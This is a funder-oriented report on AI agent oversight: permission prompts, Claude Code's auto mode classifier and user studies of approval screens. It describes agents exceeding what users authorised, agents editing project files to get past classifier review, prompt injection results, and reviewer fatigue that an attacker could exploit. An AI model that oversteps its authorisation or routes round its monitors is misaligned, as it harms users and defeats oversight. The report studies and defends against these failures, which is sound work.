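# Funding oversight features in AI agents or tools that keep people doing the work

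## The choice facing a funder and how to judge it

AI agents are programs that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks without anyone specifying each step. Their users do most of the supervising. Foundations and governments that fund AI safety can pay to improve that supervision, or they can pay for products in which a person does the thinking and the AI assists. For example, a funder with $1 million could pay for a better approval screen for a coding agent that a great many programmers already use, or support a reasoning tool with a few thousand users. The screen would reach far more people, but the company that sells the agent might have built it anyway. Much of the case for the reasoning tool rests on the hope that it helps to establish a different way of working with AI.

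### What the money could buy

When a user tells an agent to book a Friday train to Leeds, the agent searches the timetable, picks a fare, fills in the payment form and adds the trip to a calendar. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The user therefore has to get the task done and also oversee the software that does it.

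An oversight feature is any part of an agent product that lets someone or something check, stop or change what the agent does. One example is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse one action before it runs. For the train booking, it might be a box that shows the fare and the date above two buttons, one to pay and one to cancel. In plan review, the user reads, edits or rejects the agent's whole plan before work begins. A guardrail is a separate system that checks a proposed action and can block it without involving the user. Mitchell and colleagues list further designs, including batch review, where the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together. Several of these designs are meant to relieve approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people must approve many requests, nearly all harmless. Anthropic has reported approval fatigue among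 users of its coding agent Claude Code.

An augmentation tool is an AI tool designed to leave the reasoning and deciding to a person. Someone weighing a job offer in another city might use one to look up rents and to find the assumption the whole decision depends on, but would still have to make up their own mind. Such a tool is meant to support human-led use, in which the person sets the course throughout and understands the result. Any AI product can be used this way. For example, a programmer leads the work when she designs a change herself and hands an agent one small piece at a time. But a student can also paste a reasoning tool's summary into an essay unread, which is not human-led use. Funders want human-led use, and paying for an augmentation tool does not guarantee it.

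A hybrid bet is a grant for an oversight interface that is also meant to close that gap by moving agent users towards human-led use. For example, an AI travel agent might show its itinerary as a draft that the user can reorder and rewrite before it books anything. The funder hopes that people who start by checking the draft will come to plan the trip themselves and use the agent only to look things up.

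### Tractability, timing and leverage

Tractability is whether the money can achieve its purpose. An outside funder may pay for an excellent approval screen that the company then declines to ship. Timing is whether it matters that the work happens now. Leverage is how much follows from each dollar if the work succeeds. The widely used agent has an obvious advantage here, because a change to one screen reaches every user.

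Charity evaluators have a related framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013. In Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 version, importance is the good done per percent of a problem solved, tractability is the percent solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar. The framework suits a choice between whole problems. A funder choosing between two grants on the same problem needs to know more about timing, because somebody else may be about to do the same work.

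Counterfactual speed-up is how much sooner something happens because of a grant. For example, after the World Health Organization approved the RTS,S malaria vaccine in late 2021, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2023) directed $5 million to PATH, a global health organisation, so that parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi would get the vaccine about a year earlier than they otherwise would. Vaccination in those areas had begun in all three countries by March 2023, later than GiveWell's forecast of January. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) estimates that without the grant it would have begun in January 2024 at the earliest, which implies a speed-up of at least ten months. The March date is on record, but the January 2024 date is based on GiveWell's later conversations with the World Health Organization and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Even with these sources, GiveWell attached wide confidence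 intervals to its estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness.

A grant doesn't speed up work if another funder would have paid for it at the same time. GiveWell calls this funging. In *Center for Global Development — Research on why other funders don't fund opportunities* (2024), GiveWell recommended a grant to study the question, which it described as a major uncertainty in its analyses of its top charities. The problem is probably worse with AI agents, because the most likely other funder is the company that sells the agent. That company has commercial reasons to improve its own approval screen and little reason to tell a foundation when it plans to do so.

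A short gain can still be worth funding if it arrives at a crucial time or lasts long enough to build on itself, according to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that favours speeding up selected AI applications.

### Lock-in

The hope that an early gain will persist usually rests on lock-in, where one way of building or using a technology has become hard to leave. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which emerged in the early 1870s from attempts to stop the metal bars of an early typewriter from jamming. According to David (1985) in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, its lead was small at first. The United States had only slightly more than 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs had found ways to avoid the jamming. Touch typing arrived late in that decade and was adapted to QWERTY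 from the start. Firms then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that firms owned. Retraining a typist was expensive, while altering a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on one layout.

David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour. If a growing share gives a colour a strong enough advantage, one colour ends up filling almost the whole urn, and nobody can tell at the start which it will be. Early draws have the most influence. Lock-in is therefore attractive to a funder, because a small sum spent early might achieve what a large one could not later.

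The technique that most people adopt is not always the best one. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur in which technique A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, rising by 1 for every ten adoptions, while technique B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3. Beyond thirty adoptions, B would have a higher payoff than A with the same number of users. But each newcomer picks A because its current payoff is higher, so B never reaches thirty adoptions. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that an owner of B who foresaw this would sell below cost at first and recover the money later. That reply is weaker when nobody owns B or can foresee its payoffs, and a philanthropic subsidy makes most sense in those cases.

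Economists still dispute whether QWERTY is an example of this. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that it is inferior to the Dvorak layout, its best-known alternative. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that a Lieutenant Commander Dvorak conducted and wrote the 1944 US Navy study that favoured the Dvorak layout. They also argue that QWERTY was close to optimal for its first machine. In the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars appear next to each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. People can now change a computer's keyboard layout in its settings, but QWERTY still dominates.

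Laboratory evidence is no more settled. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) cites an experiment by Hossain and Morgan in which subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty rounds of competition between platforms. Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced that result, but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs players would receive outside equilibrium.

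QWERTY is at best a mild case, then. Puffert concludes that history left typists with a somewhat less efficient keyboard, but that switching would cost more than it gained. Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example. They stayed in service until nationalisation after the Second World War, although one historian Puffert cites estimates that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. The wagons had many separate owners, and the railways would have saved little until a large proportion of the wagons had been replaced. The comparison suggests judging AI products by how many separate parties would have to change together. A person can adopt a reasoning tool alone, but a company whose training, staffing and software are all built around agents would find it much harder to change course.

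Forethought names two ways of intervening before the course of AI development is fixed. Differential application development means speeding up chosen beneficial uses of AI relative to others, without changing the underlying technology. The reasoning tool would be an example. Differential paradigm development means helping a safer basic way of building AI succeed against its rivals, for instance by supporting agents assembled from visible steps over agents trained end to end. Forethought admits that the boundary is blurry, because an application of one generation can become the foundation of the next.

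### A formula for comparing grants

An oversight grant is worth the chance of adoption, times the users reached, times the harm averted per user per month, times the months gained:

**Oversight grant = p × N × h × m**

A grant for an alternative has a similar product for its direct benefit, and a further term for its effect on which way of working wins:

**Alternative grant = p′ × n × b × k + Δq × L**

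A hybrid bet starts from the oversight grant and adds the users who move:

**Hybrid bet = p × N × h × m + p × r × N × b × k**

In the hybrid case, b and k refer to the people who move. If enough people move to influence what becomes normal, that sum also includes Δq × L. A funder comparing grants of different sizes also needs to divide each result by the grant's cost.

| Symbol | Meaning | How a funder could know it |
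|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the oversight feature is adopted | Judgement beforehand, fact afterwards |
| N | Users the feature reaches | Measured, if the company shares its counts |
| h | Harm averted per user per month | Partly measured: experiments show how many errors users catch, but the cost of an error is often a judgement |
| m | Months gained | The release date is on record; the date without the grant is a judgement |
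| p′ | Chance that the alternative succeeds | Judgement beforehand, fact afterwards |
| n | Users of the alternative | Measured |
| b | Benefit per user per month | Partly measured, in trials of speed or accuracy |
| k | Months of use that would not otherwise have happened | Usage data, less a judgement of what people would have used instead |
| Δq | Change in the chance that human-led use becomes the norm | Judgement |
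| L | Value of human-led use becoming the norm | Judgement |
| r | Share of oversight users who move to human-led use | Measurable in usage logs, with a comparison group |

Tractability is represented by p and p′, and timing mostly by m and k. Leverage is represented by the remaining terms, weighed against the cost. The funder can compare the two kinds of grant only if h and b are in the same unit, so the funder must decide how much benefit gained is equal to a given amount of harm averted, and can't get that exchange rate from usage logs.

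The easiest term to take for granted in the oversight product is h, because a company can ship a new screen to everyone while users go on approving whatever appears on it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tooling is necessary but cannot by itself solve the fatigue of long sessions, and that employers also have to provide training, breaks and rotation between tasks. Their position paper relies on other people's studies, but if they are right, h could be near zero, and the product would then be small however large N is. h could even be negative, since they note that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and a large N would then multiply the damage. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a funder who pushes for a higher h may get a lower p. One way to measure part of h is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how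 many the user catches.

Nobody can run a comparable test on Δq. If human-led use became the norm, it would be very hard to show that one grant had shifted the odds, because we couldn't observe what would have happened without it. L is even harder to estimate, since it depends on what a funder believes about the long-run effects of people handing their thinking to machines. Because a tiny Δq times an enormous L can outweigh everything else in the formula, two funders who agree on every measured term may still rank the same two grants in opposite orders.

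## Claude Code's permission prompts and auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. At first, supervising it mostly meant answering permission prompts, because by default it asked for approval before every file change and every command. During 2026 Anthropic began using a guardrail instead of a person to approve actions, and made this the default. Anthropic has published detailed figures comparing people with the guardrail, but it also sells the product.

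### From prompts to a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that the prompts were cautious but kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Many users avoided the prompts by writing allow-rules, which are standing permissions for a type of command, or by using a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which turns off nearly all the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is hardly narrower, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so funding a better prompt at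 that point would not have affected those sessions.

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers. In this mode a second AI model, the classifier, judges the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic opened the mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code started in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

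On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team plans. A check designed for programmers would also cover people who use Claude for other work. All the test results below come from Claude Code, so they may not apply to the other apps.

### What happens to an action in auto mode

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks those that look old and writes a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this example, adapted from the company's incident log.

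Claude Code first checks the command against the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks it, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for a particular test command, lets it through. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code checks the type of action. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect those edits later through version control, the software that records changes to code. Deleting branches on a shared server is neither type of action, so the command goes to the classifier.

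In the March design, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. When Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons through only the flagged actions and reduces that figure to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

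The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. The classifier is instructed to judge whether the user authorised the particular action, a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. The programmer may have meant only the old branches on her own machine, so the classifier should block the deletion.

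She can still permit it by naming the branches. A general remark such as "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block on force-pushing, which means overwriting a shared history, because it doesn't specify the branch. She can also set limits in ordinary language, such as "don't push", and the classifier will treat them as a reason to block. But it finds these limits by rereading the conversation. Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it, so a deny rule is safer.

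When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts come back. Users can't change either threshold. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In auto mode, the person serves as a backstop when the classifier keeps blocking the agent.

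### How well people review the prompts

Anthropic says users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure it put at 93% in March. Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they will say no when the question is about the direction of the work. But someone may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that users are better at spotting danger in a plan than in a command.

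Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

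The testers caught the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers caught only 6 that auto mode allowed, so keeping the human prompt as a second check would have stopped 943, or about 89.6%. It would also have kept every interruption that auto mode was meant to remove. These figures make the old prompt hard to defend, even as an addition to auto mode.

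Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their attention. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts might keep the block rate closer to 17%, which would still be poor. A funder who wants to fix the prompt needs to know why people who have seen few prompts miss an obvious threat. They may not understand the command, or they may assume the agent knows what it is doing.

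The setting probably made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted. Developers working in their own code have more at stake and know better which files matter. Anthropic also designed the test of its own product, and its announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check how closely they resemble the ones on the classifier's block list. These are serious limits, but developers in their own code would still have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier.

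A minority of users could also be much more careful than the average. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result is equally consistent with about one person in seven always checking and with everyone checking about one time in seven. The difference matters because Anthropic changed its justification for auto mode. In March it said that auto mode was meant mainly for people who had been skipping permissions, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. By August Anthropic had made it the default for careful users too, reasoning that it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Careful users can switch back, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

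### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

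Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real projects, but it is weaker in other ways. Auto mode was then still a preview that people or their employers had opted into, and those early adopters may have had safer habits or less dangerous work. Many manual mode users also had broad allow-rules, so they didn't necessarily see every command. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so flagging more harmless auto mode sessions would have lowered auto mode's figure without making anyone safer. A model also did the grading, and Anthropic's announcement includes no check of its grades against human ones. The result agrees with the experiment, but the experiment should be given most of the weight.

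### What outsiders found

The first independent test gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the agent's actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it still let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

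Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous tasks on purpose. They also tested the preview in April, before Anthropic had strengthened it, and they didn't give the same tasks to human reviewers, so we don't know whether people would have done better. Their most useful finding is that about 37% of the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. When the usual command for a clean-up job wasn't available, agents often edited a file to get the same effect. In November most edits in the project folder still skipped review, though by then the classifier had rules against saving or uploading certain dangerous changes.

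The classifier is known to handle ambiguous instructions poorly. Anthropic found that in most cases where the classifier let a dangerous action through in the company's own tests, it had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the history of the code.

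Evidence on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, is also mixed. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same models with the checks off, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

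Less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against one of those models in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded in three of five runs. One version of a second attack also succeeded in three of five, and another in four of five. Rehberger cautioned that the samples were too small to give a general success rate. Still, an attacker needs only one attack that works, and a fixed set of scenarios can't rule out one that nobody has thought of yet.

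In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI security, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve one action after another. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more outside confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such a limit doesn't depend on a person or a classifier recognising the danger in time.

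Outside confirmation is difficult to get because Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode separately or release its source code. *Ajar* (2026) therefore had to measure it from inside Claude Code and could score it only on actions that Claude proposed, a smaller set than it had for the other systems it tested. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so its experiments don't measure the product that Anthropic ships.

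### What a grant could have added

Anthropic didn't need a foundation to pay for any of this. It sells models built to work for hours, and Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, calls human review "the bottleneck" once sessions run that long or in parallel. Anthropic says that users at business customers that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. People who chose auto mode may differ from those who didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the feature's effect, but it does explain why the company wanted it. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier's extra computation.

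Auto mode went from preview to default in less than five months. If a foundation had paid for a similar classifier in March, it would have gained close to zero months (*m* in the formula for oversight grants). Anthropic could also reach many people by changing a default, which no outside funder can do. Its announcement gives percentages of users but no total, so a foundation could not have filled in *N* from the published figures.

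Other companies have built similar features. OpenAI's agent Operator was designed to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user to confirm an action or hand it back for the user to change. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. These companies arrived at much the same controls independently, which suggests that the basic features will arrive without grants. That seems the most important point for a funder considering paying to build one. The similarity could also be a sign that a good shared design would spread, since these products already have places to put it.

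Testing looks more promising, as two weeks of it substantially improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent that time inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. According to Anthropic, the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

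A foundation that had paid for that pilot would mostly have saved Anthropic some money. A grant would have added more by paying for tests that no developer had ordered, such as repeated tests of several companies' agents, with full results published, flattering or not. Getting access would be difficult. Anthropic acted on Apollo's findings because it had asked for them, and *Ajar* had to work around a closed product. A funder could approach the companies first and release the money only once they had agreed to give testers access and respond to the findings.

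Auto mode does little to encourage human-led use. Anthropic says that it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which removes some points where a user might change course. At Nuro, a self-driving company, research agents run overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. People who no longer have to approve every command may pay more attention to plans and results. Anthropic has found elsewhere that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, though a person can interrupt an agent without understanding its work.

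The largest gap is in research on the human check. Anthropic compared its classifier with the existing prompt but reported no third group with a better prompt, such as one that appears rarely and states in plain language what the command would destroy. We know that the old prompt failed, but not how good a prompt could be. Anthropic has little commercial reason to find out, because even an excellent prompt interrupts the work. An outside funder could pay to test that third group using the same method, planting a dangerous command, and academic researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind. Even then, Anthropic might not ship the better prompt, since companies are competing to let their agents run longer without asking.

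## Outside experiments on approval screens

A better permission prompt can help only people who see it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files, mostly by overwriting, deleting or leaking them. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the command (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

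A clearer screen could directly help with those 31 reports, about a tenth of the total. It could help with the other group only if it made prompts bearable enough for people to switch them back on. We can't use the reports to estimate how often agents do damage, because people tend to post about the accidents that shock them, and 83 of the reports describe a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

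### One request on four screens

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The bookkeeper has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the bookkeeper can't see the problem from the request.

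Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on requests that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960.

| Screen | What it shows for the invoice request | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
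|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool, the file and the recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Time-ordered log | The exact action, the bookkeeper's original instruction and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated above the buttons | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

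On the consequence screen, the reviewer reads a statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the instruction, but no longer has to find the relevant steps in a long list.

Unsafe approvals were 31 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the plain prompt, a difference that is probably too large to be chance even with 20 people per screen. Most of the drop came from giving people more facts. The log and the consequence screen contain the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of arrangement alone. After adjustment, the consequence screen did 7.9 points better than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the better arrangement may have had no effect. Judging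 from the width of that interval, a follow-up would need roughly 90 people per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The consequence screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed for these cases and suggest a small diagram of how one file led to another.

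Volunteers made better decisions with the consequence screen but took about 17 seconds longer per decision than with the plain prompt, which adds about 14 minutes to a session with 50 requests. They also refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 for the plain prompt. A programmer who already finds prompts tiresome might respond by turning them off.

The volunteers probably also paid more attention than people do at work, since half the requests they saw were unsafe. Even with the plain prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests. In Anthropic's test, each of 1,053 testers saw a single dangerous command, and 13.6% caught it. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the rarity of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test could explain part of the gap. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare. They call their analysis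 exploratory because they didn't preregister it.

To show such a statement, a real product would need software that traces files correctly. The team built a monitor for this and tested it without human reviewers. It detected 107 of 120 prepared violations. When the team let it block actions directly, the number of attack runs with unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small open model, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120. The monitor may therefore be more useful for blocking actions than for supplying text for a screen. But it relies on complete records of what the agent has done. With partial records, it caught 64% of the violations that spanned several steps, down from 86%, and blocking every uncertain case reduced the completion rate for legitimate work to 77%.

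### Rules that users write in advance

If people don't read every request carefully, it seems sensible to let them decide some questions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered experiment with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them.

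One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that exceeded the task. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

One of the seven excessive actions was reading the user's private messages, which nobody had requested. In the group that reviewed everything, 12 of 34 people (35%) approved it. In the second group, the AI model referred it to everyone, and 19 of 44 (43%) approved it. Among the 35 people who wrote rules, ten had chosen "never" for private information, so the system blocked the action without asking. Two had chosen "allow", so it went ahead without a prompt. The other 23 had chosen "ask", and 17 of them approved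 it. In total, 19 of the 35 (54%) let the assistant read their messages. A "never" rule would not have blocked any of the necessary actions, because none of them involved private information.

The same pattern held across the seven excessive actions. People who reviewed every action blocked 60%, people assisted by the model blocked 54%, and people who wrote rules blocked 40%. After adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who reviewed everything, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 32.1. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

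The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them at the time. Rule-writers approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. This comparison is slightly skewed because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt, so the people who answered it were a more permissive set. But that can't explain the worse overall result, which counts every participant. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that any action they are asked about has already passed a check, but the experiment didn't collect their reasons.

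Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the first round of recruitment, so not everyone was randomly assigned. The first round alone gives a similar result, with rule-writers blocking 25 points less than people who reviewed everything. A more serious limitation is that an action can exceed the task without doing harm. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved and many travellers would welcome. The 20-point difference therefore isn't a direct estimate of *h*, the harm averted per user per month, though the rule-writers were also the most likely to approve a public post announcing that they were away.

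A company could easily have shipped this feature and thought it a success, because it reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person and people reported feeling in control with all three designs. Total time, including the time spent writing rules, didn't fall reliably. Yan paid participants $10 each, or about $1,200 for the 121 who finished, which is very little for learning that a plausible safety feature may weaken protection. A funder would benefit from running this kind of test before paying for such a feature.

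### More requests can mean less safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when a guardrail sends more and more actions to the same reviewer. In the model, extra requests raise safety at first because fewer dangerous actions run unchecked, but beyond some point they lower it because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything.

In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, each further request reduces the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to favour hard cases such as ambiguous or disguised commands. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to send 64% of the actions for review, and 42% of the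 dangerous ones still got through. Sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to send 72%.

The fatigue curve is simulated, not measured. Turan, an independent researcher, chose its shape and says the rise and fall in safety follows directly from that choice. Anthropic's testers showed that real reviewers don't start out perfect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, still lists the idea that people review early requests more closely than later ones as a hypothesis to test. Too many requests can probably do harm, but this evidence doesn't justify setting a product to 64%.

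In the model, an attacker can also hide a dangerous action behind harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guardrail that refers 88% of routine actions, a dangerous action hidden behind 50 harmless ones has a 40% chance of being approved. If the guardrail refers only 26% of routine actions, that chance stays at zero until the attacker adds about 100 harmless ones. Measuring the real curve would show whether this threat is serious, and Turan suggests that even a small pilot with human reviewers would help.

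Making an agent's mistakes reversible can also reduce the reviewer's work. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. It still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. After each command, it also gives the agent a list of changed files. The team set 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still reject the changes.

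On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate. But a script answered those prompts, so the experiment didn't test whether people would read a final list of changes more carefully than they read prompts. Damage that looks normal to the agent may also look normal to a tired user.

### Do developers adopt any of this?

There is no public evidence that an agent developer has adopted a result from any of these studies. The two experiments on people date from August and November 2026, so it is too early to expect much adoption of their results. But two surveys of earlier research found a wide gap between what academics propose and what companies sell.

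Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 59 papers with 21 agent products in April. Fifteen of the products asked for approval while the agent worked. None had a model check each action against the user's request or labelled data by how far the agent should trust it, the two approaches the researchers describe as academic favourites. None adjusted approval to the risk of each action either, although one system that does this had stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests while reducing usefulness by 2%.

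Those zeros depend partly on how one sorts the products. Claude Code's auto mode, in preview since March, already used a model to judge whether the user had authorised an action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June and found that models approved some actions in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. In the Claude chatbot, a model sometimes approved an action without telling the user, even when the user had selected "Needs approval". The products tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer over which users had little control. The 21 academic proposals in the survey mostly tried to avoid that choice by asking less of users or by enforcing rules without AI. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, though most of the products did.

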